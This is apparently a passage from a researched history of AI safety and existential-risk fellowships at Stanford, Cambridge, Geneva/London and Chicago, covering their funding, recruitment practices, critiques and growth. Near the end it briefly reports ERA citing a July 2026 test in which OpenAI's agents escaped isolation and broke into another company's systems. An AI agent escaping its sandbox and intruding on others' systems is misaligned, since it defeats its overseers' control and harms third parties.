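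At the end of the trial, each participant chose a piece of research from Hubinger's list and wrote a clearer, expanded version of it. Most of the originals were posts on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers in the field. SERI planned to publish 10 to 15 of the new versions that December, on the Alignment Forum and its parent site, LessWrong. The exercise tested understanding more than originality, which was sensible for beginners, since someone who cannot explain another researcher's argument is unlikely to improve on it.

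Open Philanthropy described the first full programme as two months of student research under a mentor. By the summer of 2022 the programme had three stages, which *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (Kidd, Warlop and Z, 2022) described to applicants. Participants spent about ten hours a week for four weeks reading about and discussing one line of alignment research. They then worked with an established researcher for two weeks to find out whether they suited each other. If this went well, they moved to Berkeley for eight weeks of full-time research, sharing housing and offices and meeting the area's alignment researchers. MATS paid them $6,000 after the first two stages and another $16,000 at the end, and covered their expenses. An ordinary SERI summer fellow received $7,500 that year.

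MATS wanted applicants who already knew the field about as well as someone who had finished AGI Safety Fundamentals, a reading course run by EA Cambridge. They also needed research experience in a technical subject and a strong wish to make alignment their career. Each mentor wrote the selection questions for their own applicants. The organisers considered mentors' time the scarcest resource, so they would rather turn away a strong candidate than admit a weak one.

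MATS was therefore trying to help people who could do alignment research, not to win over undecided students. Kidd and colleagues argued that many such people were held back by ordinary obstacles, such as a lack of money, peers or contacts, or a reluctance to take risks. If they were right, the programme could make a large difference to someone who was already fully committed. However, one reader pointed out that a scholar who did not get on with a mentor could lose the Berkeley place in mid-July, when other internships had gone, and that this would put off the cautious people MATS hoped to help. The reader suggested shorter trials with two or three mentors, or a promise of other paid work.

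The summer call listed six mentors, and the call for the following winter, *SERI MATS Program Winter 2022 Cohort*, listed 17. Conjecture, an AI company, hosted a London extension for scholars who had started in Berkeley, according to Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS Program in London* (2022).

MATS separated from Stanford gradually. In 2022 its organisers still used a Stanford email address. Longterm Wiki dates MATS's independence to the summer of 2023, but Open Philanthropy described that year's cohort, the fourth, as a collaboration with SERI. MATS probably lost little by leaving, because its scholars had been living in Berkeley since 2022 and its funding had never gone through the university.

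By 2023 some people in the field worried that programmes like MATS were recruiting too many people too quickly. In their reply, *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns*, the organisers accepted that rapid growth was risky if advanced AI was still a long way off. But they thought it was probably close, and wanted as many researchers working in parallel as the supply of mentors and talent allowed. They had also begun to advertise specifically to university AI safety groups, which had grown quickly over the previous year.

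### Stanford AI Alignment

Gabriel Mukobi started one of these groups, Stanford AI Alignment (SAIA), in 2022. According to a Washington Post report by Nitasha Tiku, reprinted in the Anchorage Daily News in July 2023, he first heard during a gap year in the pandemic that AI might wipe out humanity, and found it hard to believe. At the time he cared more about ending animal agriculture. Then he joined Stanford EA, and by 2022 AI was improving so fast that the warnings no longer seemed far-fetched to him.

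SAIA grew out of Stanford EA. Mukobi gave several reasons for the split in *The Tree of Life*, his published plan for the new group. When Stanford EA emailed students about a talk on alignment, people its organisers had never met came to dinner. Some had heard of the group's introductory fellowship and decided not to apply. Some existing members felt that Stanford EA had become a club about AI with no room for other causes. A separate group could attract the newcomers without asking them to become effective altruists, and Stanford EA could go back to comparing causes.

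The plan took its title from a diagram that looked roughly like a tree. SAIA would first reach a wide pool of students through university email lists, other clubs and short announcements at the start of lectures. They would come to an hour-long introduction with free food and books, and sign up for a reading group. Mukobi expected many to discover there that they did not want to work on AI safety, and did not think this was bad. Those who finished the reading group, were still interested and seemed promising would become core members, with regular one-to-one meetings, weekly coworking sessions and invitations to retreats. SAIA would do everything it could to find them jobs in alignment, and once employed, they would come back to advise younger students.

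Mukobi estimated that an organiser working ten hours a week could support 16 people in reading groups and five core members. He borrowed much of the plan from organisers at Georgia Tech and Harvard, and admitted that only parts of it had been tried.

SAIA's main measure of success would be the number of students it "counterfactually" steered into useful alignment careers. This standard was more demanding than that of most programmes, because it excluded students who would have found the field anyway. Mukobi believed that many exceptional students never heard of alignment and went into finance, technology or consulting instead. A group that recruited widely from the student body was more likely to find them than a fellowship advertised on the EA Forum.

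The plan assumed that the field was short of talented people. *Bad Omens in Current Community Building*, a criticism of recruitment in effective altruism, had pointed out that jobs in the movement attracted far more applicants than necessary, so only some kinds of talent could be scarce. Mukobi partly anticipated this objection. He thought the shortage was greatest in governance, security, operations and other work outside technical research, and expected the field to have more room by the time a first-year student graduated.

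Some of SAIA's students might also use what they learned to make AI more powerful instead of safer. Mukobi planned to reduce this risk by selecting people who cared about safety before offering them training. He argued that the group would do good even if it produced equal numbers of safety and capabilities researchers, because so few people worked on safety that each new one mattered more. His argument is plausible for an average recruit, but it would not hold if one exceptional engineer sped up a leading company's work.

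In September 2022, Mukobi emailed Stanford's student lists about a student-led, for-credit seminar on AI safety, offering free boba tea to anyone who came to a half-hour introduction. The release of ChatGPT that November made recruitment easier, and by July 2023, 100 students had completed SAIA's introductory and intermediate discussion courses. Luby and Edwards had taught about that many freshmen a year in THINK 65, but SAIA's students had chosen to study AI. The count of completions does not measure how many students changed their careers. In June 2023, Mukobi called the first year quite successful and added that the group had diverged significantly from parts of the plan.

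By then, about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe, including Harvard, MIT, Georgia Tech, Columbia and New York University, had AI safety groups, most of them less than 18 months old. Some of the people behind the groups came from the older initiatives. In December 2022, Jeyapragasan, SERI's programme director, announced a new alignment initiative in Boston and Cambridge, Massachusetts, according to EA Forum's *Building the field of AI safety*.

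### What money could buy

Tiku's report made these groups known outside their own circles and presented them as part of a campaign by wealthy technology donors to recruit elite students. Effective altruists disagreed about whether it was fair. In the comments on *Washington Post article about EA university groups* (Lizka, 2023), Nathan Young found nothing egregious in the report. Jeff Kaufman objected to its description of rogue AI as a "purely hypothetical" danger, arguing that every other way humanity might die out is hypothetical too.

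According to Tiku, Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars building a supply of people to fight rogue AI. Its fellowship for organisers could pay student leaders up to $80,000 a year, plus up to $100,000 for their groups' expenses. Other benefits included free books, expenses-paid workshops and travel to conferences. Tiku wrote that the grants, shared offices and leadership roles for inexperienced graduates built a close-knit community. Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at Princeton, told her that the movement had influenced AI culture through social structures for exchanging ideas.

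Aaron Gertler of Open Philanthropy replied in Lizka's thread the next day. He said the half a billion dollars covered eight years of spending on AI, including some broader work on effective altruism and existential risk. Less than 5 per cent of it had gone to student groups, courses and the like. Most organisers received much less than $80,000, a full-time rate, and nearly all groups had budgets far below $100,000. He gave one American group's costs as a typical example: about $2,800 for food, $1,500 for books, $200 for digital services and $3,000 for a yearly retreat.

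These figures correct the impression that ordinary members were being paid to believe in rogue AI. But five per cent of half a billion dollars is still $25 million, and a group can influence students with much less. Mukobi's plan referred to an audience "captive with free food and books for an hour". It also said that people often need a sense of status to be motivated, and proposed to provide it by publicising members' prizes and well-paid jobs. Plenty of student clubs offer free food, and banks and consultancies spend heavily on recruiting at Stanford. Boba tea might bring a student to a meeting, but it is unlikely to determine a career. The prospect of a well-paid job with people who admire you is a stronger inducement, which Gertler's figures do not cover.

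### Forum posts and peer review

Edwards, who had taught students about AI risk since 2019, was uneasy about where they got their information. He liked how readable the posts on online forums were, and he noticed that the forums worked a little like peer review, since authors changed their posts in response to comments. But the posts didn't have to pass expert review, and he described the result as "a kind of alternate universe where the academic world is being cut out".

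The initiatives' own records support Edwards on this point. MATS's first scholars rewrote forum posts for publication on the same forums, and CERI intended most of its fellows' projects for readers within effective altruism. Students trained this way could become good at persuading people who already shared their assumptions without ever having to persuade anyone else.

Peer review in computer science has serious problems. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, complained that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper. Reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and some pass the job to ChatGPT. Machine learning researchers of all kinds, not just those working on alignment, now avoid the delay by posting papers online before review. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving,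 nevertheless concluded that ideas in AI safety were not getting enough scrutiny. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, had asked researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual venues. Some said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, and others said they did not know how to write papers for them.

The first of those answers is worrying, because peer review is most useful when it reaches people the author would not have thought to ask. The second is a problem a university can fix. Mukobi's plan encouraged students to publish at mainstream machine learning conferences, and Edwards told Tiku that a postdoctoral fellow would soon teach alignment in Stanford's computer science department as "a regular Stanford class".

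### Rogue AI and present harms

Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, told Tiku that the conversation had been "hijacked". She and other critics thought talk of extinction distracted from harms AI was already causing, such as racist algorithms in mortgage lending and the unpaid use of artists' work to train models.

Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, agreed that algorithmic racism deserved a robust response, but said that both it and the more extreme dangers came from AI systems that do not behave as their programmers intended. He said Open Philanthropy had chosen the theoretical risks because few others were paying attention to them, and compared this with its work on pandemics before COVID-19. Gertler added that nobody considers a warning about catastrophic sea-level rise a distraction from today's bad weather, and that some of the same safeguards might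 help with both kinds of AI harm.

Levine's argument works for a lending algorithm that discriminates when its designers did not want it to, but not for the artists. A company that trains a model on their pictures without paying does so on purpose, and a perfectly aligned model would not get them any money. Gertler's comparison shows that a person can worry about both kinds of harm without contradiction, but grants and journalists' time are limited. Ahmed later said, in UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, that work aimed at human-level AI was receiving far more funding than efforts to reduce everyday harms.

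Whether the campus groups drew people away from work on problems such as biased algorithms depends on what their members would have done otherwise. If Mukobi was right that they would have gone into finance or consulting, SAIA drew few people away from that work. Gebru had a stronger case if SAIA mostly attracted students who wanted to make technology fairer. Mukobi himself had moved from animal welfare, which concerns present harms, though not ones caused by AI.

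The Stanford professors Luby and Edwards disagreed about how serious the danger from AI was. Luby had changed the order of his AI lectures so that students would see the imminent risks, and said that no one had to "drink the EA Kool-Aid" to be concerned. Edwards still considered climate change a bigger threat. He thought AI could not take over the computers it would need to end humanity, because too many people would be involved in running them for the next 20 or 30 years. But ChatGPT had convinced him that there should be room to think about AI safety. Freshmen who took their course in 2023 would have heard both opinions, which would have been less likely in a reading group run by enthusiasts.

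### The "unaligned" professors

Tiku quoted a sentence from Mukobi's plan that looked bad for SAIA: "we'll prioritize students and avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors." Mukobi used "unaligned" to mean professors who did not think alignment was worth working on. A group that avoids the experts most likely to disagree with it can give beginners a false impression of how widely experts share its views.

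The full sentence in Mukobi's plan is milder. The policy would last until SAIA had a more solid reputation, and perhaps until the divide between alignment researchers and those building more powerful systems had narrowed. SAIA could still ask professors for permission to speak briefly in their classes. Elsewhere in the plan, Mukobi counted the group's reputation among AI professors as one measure of its success, and hoped to attach SAIA to SERI or the university's Center for AI Safety.

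These qualifications make it unlikely that SAIA meant to avoid criticism permanently. But the exception allowed the group to recruit a professor's students without hearing the professor's objections, and students would be forming their opinions while SAIA kept its distance. A debate with a sceptical professor in the first term would have done SAIA little harm. It might have lost the group some recruits, but probably the least committed ones. Mukobi did not say in his later note whether this was one of the parts of the plan that the group had dropped. When Tiku told him that some people found the movement cultish, he said he understood the concern.

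Tiku also noted that Mukobi's September email mentioned neither effective altruism nor longtermism. A reader had made a similar complaint about Cambridge's introductory course a month before. The omission is easier to defend in SAIA's case, because the group existed partly for students who wanted to work on alignment without joining the movement. The email was also open about the group's most controversial belief, warning of "human extinction or our permanent disempowerment". But a student deciding whether to trust a reading list might reasonably want to know that the movement's members and donors had shaped the courses and were paying many of the organisers.

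The connection could also embarrass SAIA. The group stopped giving away copies of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* after a decades-old message surfaced in January 2023 in which he had called black people less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. Mukobi, who identifies as biracial, saw the message as Bostrom's failure rather than the movement's.

### Pressure to agree

In 2022, Ahmed and four colleagues began studying the people who work on AI safety. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues (2024) argued that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk had merged into one community with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. They examined web forums and careers advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. In their account, these reinforced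 one another, so the community recruited people and produced its evidence through the same channels.

The study begins with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and ends up building language models at a technology company. The researchers considered this close to a real path, but campus groups were not one of the four subjects they analyzed. The study therefore helps explain how a club like SAIA could draw someone in, but it does not show how often this happened. It is also not independent of Tiku's article, because Ahmed said on a 2024 podcast, Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, that her team's work had partly inspired the Washington Post's reporting.

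Ahmed remained critical of the field and wanted its leaders to say what would be lost if they were wrong. But she found most of the people she interviewed very earnest. Many were looking for a place where others would take their worries seriously, and not all of them were effective altruists or longtermists. This suggests that the groups' social appeal mattered at least as much as the money.

A month after Tiku's report, Banerjee (2023) made a more personal criticism in *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, explaining why he had resigned as president of Columbia University's effective altruism group and left the movement. Only three months after he got involved, the group had flown him to a conference in San Francisco and an exclusive retreat. Nearly everyone he met at the retreat thought AI safety was the most important cause, and he went home thinking so too. Several months later, he decided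 that he had been talked into this view.

As president, Banerjee asked the five participants in an introductory course to name the world's most pressing problem. Two said AI safety, though neither had any background in AI; two said global health, and one said climate change. He encouraged the two who chose AI safety to apply for conferences and workshops, and did not follow up with the others. If many organisers do this, a group can fill with people worried about AI without changing anyone's mind. Banerjee suspected that he had exaggerated the influence of persuasive organisers, and that the most involved members were usually those whose views already fitted the movement.

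One reader did not see why the lack of a background in AI mattered, since nobody expects a student to have studied climate science before deciding that climate change is the most important problem. Banerjee had a stronger argument against the way people reached their conclusions at retreats. A newcomer spent up to five days in an unfamiliar place hearing confident claims, had no time to look up the counterarguments, and would find it awkward to contradict the hosts. But when he once ran a retreat himself, for newcomers from four universities, he failed to convince any of them to take effective altruism seriously and felt that he had let the movement down.

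The philosopher William MacAskill, one of effective altruism's founders, replied that he had also felt social pressure to hold particular beliefs, including high estimates of the risk from AI. He thought local groups were especially vulnerable because an organiser can easily count new AI safety researchers, but not people who have thought hard and reached their own conclusions. He mainly suggested that AI safety become a separate movement. Another reader feared that this would leave each side with even less variety of opinion. A third had worked on intensive workshops that taught people to reason without pushing them towards any cause. That reader was dismayed to learn that retreats elsewhere did the opposite, and became much less supportive of university recruitment as it then worked.

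The head of university groups at the Centre for Effective Altruism apologised for Banerjee's experience at one of its events. She said her team's most common reason for refusing to support a new group was that its organisers agreed with the movement's ideas without understanding the arguments for and against them. She still valued retreats because students rarely set aside time to think about how they want to live, but she advised people to keep friends outside the movement who could challenge them.

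Banerjee was describing Columbia and a few other selective American universities, so his evidence applies only indirectly to SERI, CERI or SAIA. Stanford had separated its AI group from its effective altruism group a year before MacAskill recommended something similar. SAIA's plan reserved retreats for core members, who would first have spent weeks reading about and discussing the subject. CERI's fellows, however, lived for a whole summer with people who shared their concerns. Social pressure may have contributed to climate change's fall in the 2022 joint survey's ranking of risks, but good arguments may have contributed too.

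Banerjee also called his own pay for running the Columbia group outrageous. He said it had not made him take the job more seriously, and he doubted that pay led other organisers to work much longer hours. He proposed paying only students who needed the money, or cutting the rate to about $15 an hour.

Open Philanthropy's own surveys contradicted part of this. *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding* (Rose, 2024) reports that organisers said pay had made them more motivated and effective and had increased their hours, and that some could not have done the work without it. These were recipients' own estimates, and they may have overstated the benefits because they were answering their funder. The organisers also said that other students often disapproved of the payments, and some organisers avoided mentioning them. Open Philanthropy stopped offering stipends to new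 undergraduate organisers at the end of 2024 but continued to pay for AI safety groups' expenses. Oliver Habryka criticised the change because he thought it wrong to give up a cost-effective use of money to look frugal. Another reader wanted an exception for students in financial need, as Banerjee had, because otherwise only those who could afford to work unpaid would get the experience.

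## 2023–2026: from student projects to standing organisations

By the end of 2022 CERI supported several projects, and its summer fellowship had outgrown the rest. That December Shiralkar announced that a new non-profit project, ERA, would take over the fellowship. CERI would return to being a student group and concentrate on events for people in and around Cambridge.

### Leaving the student group

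Shiralkar's main reason for the split was that a team working only on the fellowship could improve it more systematically. The split also made practical sense, because a programme with 650 applicants in April and two dozen residents in July needs somebody to keep working through the months in between, when students have exams.

The new name ended the confusion with the other "-ERI" groups, but it dropped the word "Cambridge". One reader, Chris Leong, would have kept the word for its prestige, which in Leong's experience effective altruists tend to underrate. Shiralkar replied that the organisers might one day want to run a similar programme elsewhere. ERA still runs its fellowship in Cambridge and now calls it the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, so Leong's argument seems to have had some merit.

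After the split, students no longer ran the fellowship, but it remained connected to effective altruism. In 2023 ERA's fiscal sponsor was Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with close ties to the movement.

### The summer of 2023

ERA's first fellowship lasted eight weeks and had 24 fellows. In their review for ERA, Gideon Futerman and Shiralkar counted 34 speaker events, more than four a week. The summer began with two days of introductory talks, mostly by CSER researchers, because some fellows had never worked on existential risk. These newcomers got the most out of the talks.

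The organisers tried to avoid pushing a single view. They wrote to fellows that ERA had no official line on most questions about existential risk, and that nobody had to support or oppose effective altruism. They also asked anyone who felt pressure to agree to tell them. Banerjee published his complaint about one-sided retreats that same summer.

A message like this is weak evidence, since people who feel pressure to agree with their hosts may not tell them. The choice of speakers, who included both members and critics of the effective altruism movement, is better evidence. Luke Kemp, a co-author of *Democratising Risk*, led two of the introductory sessions, and the philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of longtermism, spoke near the end of the summer. Futerman and Shiralkar had only medium confidence that the opening workshop had encouraged open argument, and thought the particular people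 they had admitted also mattered.

Fellows' ratings were lower for research skills (7.1 out of 10) than for knowledge (8.4), an awkward result for a programme that set out to train researchers. ERA had offered sessions on literature reviews, writing and forecasting, but not enough on the methods that particular projects required. It admitted that its attempts at this training had been rather unsuccessful. A fellow working on the theory of AI agents and one working on treaties need almost entirely different methods, and each may be the only person in a group of 24 who needs them. The problem would have been easier if ERA had specialised in one risk.

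The organisers had also planned networking for the last weeks, but this mostly did not happen because August is a bad month for events and the fellows by then wanted to get on with their research. Many of them still rated their contact with one another as the most important part of the summer.

Fellows from CHERI and XLab joined some of the later sessions, and the quality did not seem to suffer. Many of the talks were online and cost almost nothing, so one series could have served all the programmes. But the programmes would have had to keep working on the same subjects, and about three-quarters of ERA's events that summer were not about AI.

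### Why ERA chose AI

In 2024 ERA limited its fellowship to AI. When a reader asked why, ERA mainly cited the local supply of mentors and the later careers of its AI fellows.

ERA had partners at CSER and at two other Cambridge University groups, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and the Krueger AI Safety Lab. It also shared an office with the Cambridge AI Safety Hub. These were advantages for fellows working on AI, but they were a weaker reason to turn away everyone else. CSER researchers had given talks on climate change and nuclear risk the previous summer, so Cambridge had experts on those subjects too. Mentors also don't have to live nearby. Pivotal told a reader in the same year that it was not very worried about access to mentors, because it expected most meetings to be online. Local advantages can also disappear quickly. The Krueger lab's namesake, David Krueger,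 is now a professor in Montreal.

The argument from careers rested on six alumni stories that ERA had published. Four of the six people had continued to work on AI safety after the fellowship, which is thin evidence. If only half of all fellows had worked on AI, there would still be about a one-in-three chance that a random six included at least four of them. ERA did not pick the six at random, and organisations tend to publish their best stories. There were only about 60 past fellows, and a table of what each was doing, sorted by subject, would have been much more convincing.

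ERA acknowledged that the stories contained little about fellows in other areas. It thought they showed that a young researcher could make a difference more easily in AI organisations than in established fields such as nuclear policy or climate change. This is plausible, because a new field has fewer senior people. But the argument is mainly about jobs, and a good paper on nuclear winter is useful even if its author then leaves the field. Also, if jobs in AI safety were easier to get, more of the AI fellows would have got one without ERA's help.

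ERA also said that AI safety was important and that there was a timely chance to influence how the technology developed. That was a better reason than the six stories, and probably the one that mattered most.

### ERA's fellows now

ERA now runs two cohorts a year. The 2026 winter cohort started on 2 February, according to Mansoura University's *The Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship (Winter 2026)*. The summer cohort ran from 6 July to 11 September, according to *ERA*, a notice from C2D3, a data science centre at Cambridge. The next cohort begins on 18 January 2027.

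Fellows join one of three tracks. Technical AI safety covers work on the systems themselves, such as testing them for dangerous abilities. AI governance covers laws, company policies and agreements between countries. Technical AI governance covers the tools that make such rules enforceable. A fellow on this track might study how a government could check a company's claims about the computing power it had used without seeing its trade secrets.

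ERA's *Announcing the AIxBiosecurity Research Fellowship* also introduced a separate programme with the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub. The fellowship pays people to study how advances in AI make biological threats worse and what might reduce the danger. The first call was for an eight-week fellowship, and EBRC's *Internship at Cambridge Biosecurity Hub* advertised a ten-week round for summer 2026, aimed at graduate students. Biosecurity has therefore returned to the Cambridge fellowships, but only where it overlaps with AI.

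The fellows have changed at least as much as the subjects. More than 60 per cent of CERI's fellows in 2022 were undergraduates. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* describes only three of the 24 fellows as undergraduates, and the share is still only about a fifth if it includes two engineering students who may also have been undergraduates. The other fellows included a former adviser to the Spanish prime minister's office, a lawyer with experience of criminal prosecution, and someone who had spent ten years at Google.

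At least nine of the 24 had already completed a course or fellowship, or held a job, in AI safety or policy. One had done two other technical fellowships, including MATS. ERA can hardly have introduced these people to the field, though it may have given them a useful contact or time for a project they could not otherwise have done. The case for the mid-career fellows is different, because a lawyer who spends ten weeks on the criminal liability of AI companies may be changing career direction and brings knowledge that a second-year student doesn't have.

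ERA has made this shift deliberately. Its *About the Fellowship* invites researchers at any career stage and professionals from fields such as law, security and economics, and the only formal requirement is a minimum age of 18. ERA calls the January 2027 round a "research and entrepreneurship programme". In its call for applications, ERA argued that the next two or three years could be critical, citing a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped their isolation during a test and broke into another company's systems. An organiser who believes this has good reason to prefer a security engineer to a first-year student graduating in 2029.

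ERA fellows in the January 2027 cohort receive £10,000. A year earlier, ERA paid a salary equivalent to £34,125 a year, or about £5,250 for eight weeks, and provided free accommodation. The new offer lists meals, travel and visa support but not housing, so part of the increase probably goes on rent. The application still takes about two hours, as it did in 2022, when critics complained that it wasted time. About a fifth of applicants then reach the first of two interviews.

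ERA now resembles an ordinary employer. In late 2025 it advertised for a full-time programme manager or director on a salary of £45,158 to £70,000. It also offers its best fellows funded research posts of six months or more after the fellowship ends.

### From Geneva to London

In 2024 CHERI became Pivotal Research and moved its fellowship to London. Nederlof stepped back to become an adviser. The new co-directors were Häberli, who had been CHERI's programme director, and Tilman Räuker, who had managed technical AI safety research at ERA.

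A reader called Oscar wondered whether London was a good choice, given that it already had many similar projects and mainland Europe had few. Pivotal Research largely agreed about the drawbacks, but said Switzerland had too few people working on catastrophic risks. It had also learned that a fellowship is a poor way to create a new centre for this work, because it lasts only a couple of months a year and most people leave afterwards. This was disappointing because one of the hopes behind CHERI's first grant was Ozzie Gooen's idea that other cities could copy the model if it worked. CHERI had shown that a group in a new city could run a summer programme, but not that the programme would have much lasting effect there.

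The London fellows work at the London Initiative for Safe AI, an office they share with other AI safety organisations. CHERI (2023) had accepted only current students, new students and that year's graduates. Pivotal opened the programme to anyone. Its *9+ weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* describes fellows ranging from an 18-year-old undergraduate to a software engineer with 20 years of experience.

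Pivotal has also changed how fellows get their projects. In 2024, applicants sent in a preliminary proposal, and staff helped those they accepted find a mentor. Häberli and Tilman (2025) announced in *Applications Open* that Pivotal would choose the mentors first and let people apply to work with them. MATS had selected its scholars in much the same way since 2022. This method makes a bad match between fellow and mentor less likely.

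Pivotal expected to accept around 3 per cent of applicants for its summer 2026 cohort of about 25. It also offered $1,000 to anyone who recommended a successful candidate, ten times its 2024 reward. With such a low acceptance rate, Pivotal does not need more applicants, so the reward makes sense only if it thinks that a few exceptional people never apply and that finding one is worth a lot of money.

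"Summer research fellowship" no longer describes Pivotal very well. It now offers up to six months of extra funding, and about 90 per cent of those who applied for it in a recent cohort received it. Häberli has since announced an AI safety programme of at least 15 weeks, starting in January.

In 2024 biosecurity was one of Pivotal's three areas, alongside technical AI safety and AI governance. By the summer of 2025 Pivotal had narrowed its biology projects to those involving AI. In 2026 it widened its scope again with the Frontier Biodefense Fellowship, a separate nine-week programme for at least 20 people. The listed project areas include protective equipment, outbreak detection and medical countermeasures.

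In its case for the new programme, Pivotal argued that screening DNA orders and putting safeguards on AI models can help prevent an attack, but that prevention has to work every time. An attacker could also choose from a vast number of pathogens, but they can enter the human body in only a few ways, so good masks and clean indoor air would protect people without anyone having to predict the pathogen. Pivotal cited an estimate that about 160 people work full-time on biological threats to human survival, and perhaps fewer than 30 of them on defences of this kind.

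If that estimate is right, a single cohort could greatly increase the number of people in the field, but there are very few experts to supervise them. Pivotal was unsure whether it could find enough mentors for later cohorts. Concern about AI was also behind the new biology programme, which Pivotal did not present as an alternative to work on AI. It expected AI to help attackers before it helped defenders, and wanted protection in place for the years in between.

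### XLab's change of audience

The Chicago programme stayed open to newcomers for longer than the others. For the summer of 2023, the UChicago Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab) invited people to try out existential risk as a new area. In 2024 it accepted students from any discipline and level of experience to work on AI, pathogens, nuclear weapons or "risk multipliers" such as climate-induced migration. One former fellow had known nobody else interested in existential risk before the programme and said that meeting the others was really valuable. UChicagoGRAD, the university's office for graduate students, advertised the same range of subjects for 2025.

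The 2026 fellowship was much narrower. According to *Summer AI Safety Opportunities at UChicago XLab*, it covered AI safety, nuclear security and the overlap between them. The ideal applicant already knew the field and its open questions. Anyone with a technical project was expected to have completed the AI safety training course ARENA or something similar.

These requirements probably improved the research, but they also removed what had made Chicago unusual, which was that most of its 2022 fellows were new to existential risk. Someone like them would have struggled to get a place in 2026. XLab's organisers argued that AI safety is so young that a dedicated junior researcher can reach the frontier in months. That is a good reason to offer such a person a summer place, but not a reason to require that they had already chosen the field.

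The narrowing also seems inconsistent with what Holz told Physics Today that June, which was that students at XLab want to be broadly informed and are not satisfied when told to pick a single threat. Projects that combine AI with nuclear weapons partly meet this wish, but a student who wanted to combine AI with pandemics would have had a harder time.

XLab still leaves more of the research to its fellows than Pivotal does. Each fellow chooses a question, defends its importance and, with help from the staff, asks an expert to be their adviser. Fellows must produce something substantial, such as a journal article or white paper. This suits people who can already work independently, which may be one reason the organisers have become more selective.

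Outside the fellowship, XLab has taken on many of the functions of a university centre. It runs an undergraduate class called "Are we doomed?", supports student research year-round and organises conferences. A University of Chicago job advertisement, *XLab Nuclear Program Lead*, offers $72,000 to $83,500 for someone to run XLab's nuclear work, which has included an assembly of Nobel laureates on preventing nuclear war. Holz hopes to offer a degree eventually and to create a new academic discipline.

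### SERI stays at Stanford

SERI has changed less than the others, partly because its fastest-growing project, MATS, left. While MATS trained hundreds of people in Berkeley, SERI went back to teaching students at its own university. It admitted summer fellows from all over the world in 2021 and 2022, but the 2025 programme was open only to Stanford students, according to the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *SERI Summer Fellowship*, and the same rule applied in 2026.

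The 2026 fellows worked full-time on campus for ten weeks, on projects that could address any of the four main threats. They met weekly with a mentor and in group seminars, and finished with a poster and a presentation. The stipend was $8,000, only $500 more than in 2020. CISAC's application page showed 164 active applications, so there was plenty of interest even without outside applicants.

SERI's position inside CISAC helps explain why its focus has stayed broad. CISAC has worked on nuclear weapons and international security for decades, and neither of SERI's founding professors made a career in AI. Luby, for example, is helping to design a bioreactor that would turn waste methane into protein for fish farms. If it can make a profit in normal times, it could also supply food after a disaster.

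The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) has held a conference or symposium every year since 2023, as the menu on its *Doug Rosales* page shows, and its site also lists current and past courses. In-person registration for the symposium on 3 April 2026 filled up. Stuart Russell opened the event and was one of several speakers who had appeared at the 2021 conference or worked with SERI's fellows. The programme had two sessions each on AI and biodefence, and one each on weapons of mass destruction, energy and the environment, and public opinion about strategic risks. Luby spoke at the close.

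The 2021 conference promised students a chance to meet funders and employers. The 2026 conference was much closer to an ordinary academic one, though a student could still have made a useful contact there. Its speakers were mostly academics, policy experts and people from biosecurity organisations, and the programme set aside lunchtime for student clubs and a poster session.

SERI's narrower admissions may make it better at recruiting newcomers than the larger programmes. A Stanford student who cares about climate change can apply without competing against people from three other AI safety fellowships. But nobody has published figures on how many recent fellows were new to the subject, and SERI would also be the obvious choice for a student who already wanted to work on existential risk.

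### What students still run

Paid staff or academics, rather than students, now run all four fellowships, and two no longer belong to a university.

| Fellowship | Who runs it | Who can apply | Subjects | Latest published stipend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERA | Staff of an independent organisation in Cambridge | Anyone aged 18 or over | AI, with a separate programme on AI and biosecurity | £10,000 |
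| Pivotal | Staff of an independent organisation, with its fellowships in London | Anyone aged 18 or over for biodefence; no student requirement for AI | AI, with a separate programme on biodefence | £6,000–£8,000 |
| XLab | A university laboratory under Holz | Students and early-career researchers allowed to work in the United States | AI safety and nuclear security | $10,000, with housing and meals |
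| SERI | Professors and staff at Stanford | Stanford students | AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change | $8,000 |

The student group that kept the name CERI is the best candidate for the label. In November 2023 it held a weekend hackathon with £500 in prizes and an office open until two in the morning, according to All Hackathons. Its most recent known event is the March 2025 careers talk with CSER, listed in Cambridge Festival's *Exploring Careers in Existential Risk*. Both took place in the same building on Sidney Street. CERI began by paying ten people to do research for a summer, but its known events after the split were much smaller.

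The Cambridge AI Safety Hub is more active and harder to classify. Its Students' Union page lists courses, research paper discussions, social events and a six-week introduction called the AI Safety Fast-Track. The hub also runs MARS, which pairs students and other beginners with experienced researchers. The fifth round of MARS offered more than 20 projects, and the Oxford Mathematical Institute advertised the round to its own students because the opening week was in Oxford.

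Students help run the Hub through a committee, but it also has paid staff, so calling it "student-led" would be misleading. In July 2025 the Cambridge AI Safety Hub (2025) offered £50,000 to £56,000 for a full-time manager to build a reliable pipeline "from education to real jobs". The Hub belongs to Meridian, a shared workspace for more than 100 people in the city. Open Philanthropy helped pay the Hub's salaries, and Good Ventures' *Meridian* (2024) records another grant for the workspace.

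Zach Liu's route to a 2026 ERA fellowship shows how these organisations now fit together. Liu, an engineering student at Cambridge, ran the Hub's student committee for a couple of years and took part in MARS before joining ERA. If the Hub and ERA each counted him as a success, as they reasonably could, a donor adding up their results would count him twice.

At Chicago, undergraduates started an AI safety group within XLab. Jo Jiao, a co-founder, told Physics Today that the group hosts speakers, runs research groups and offers a fellowship for students who want to learn about the field. Jiao described university students as the start of the "talent pipeline", a phrase Founders Pledge had used about SERI five years earlier.

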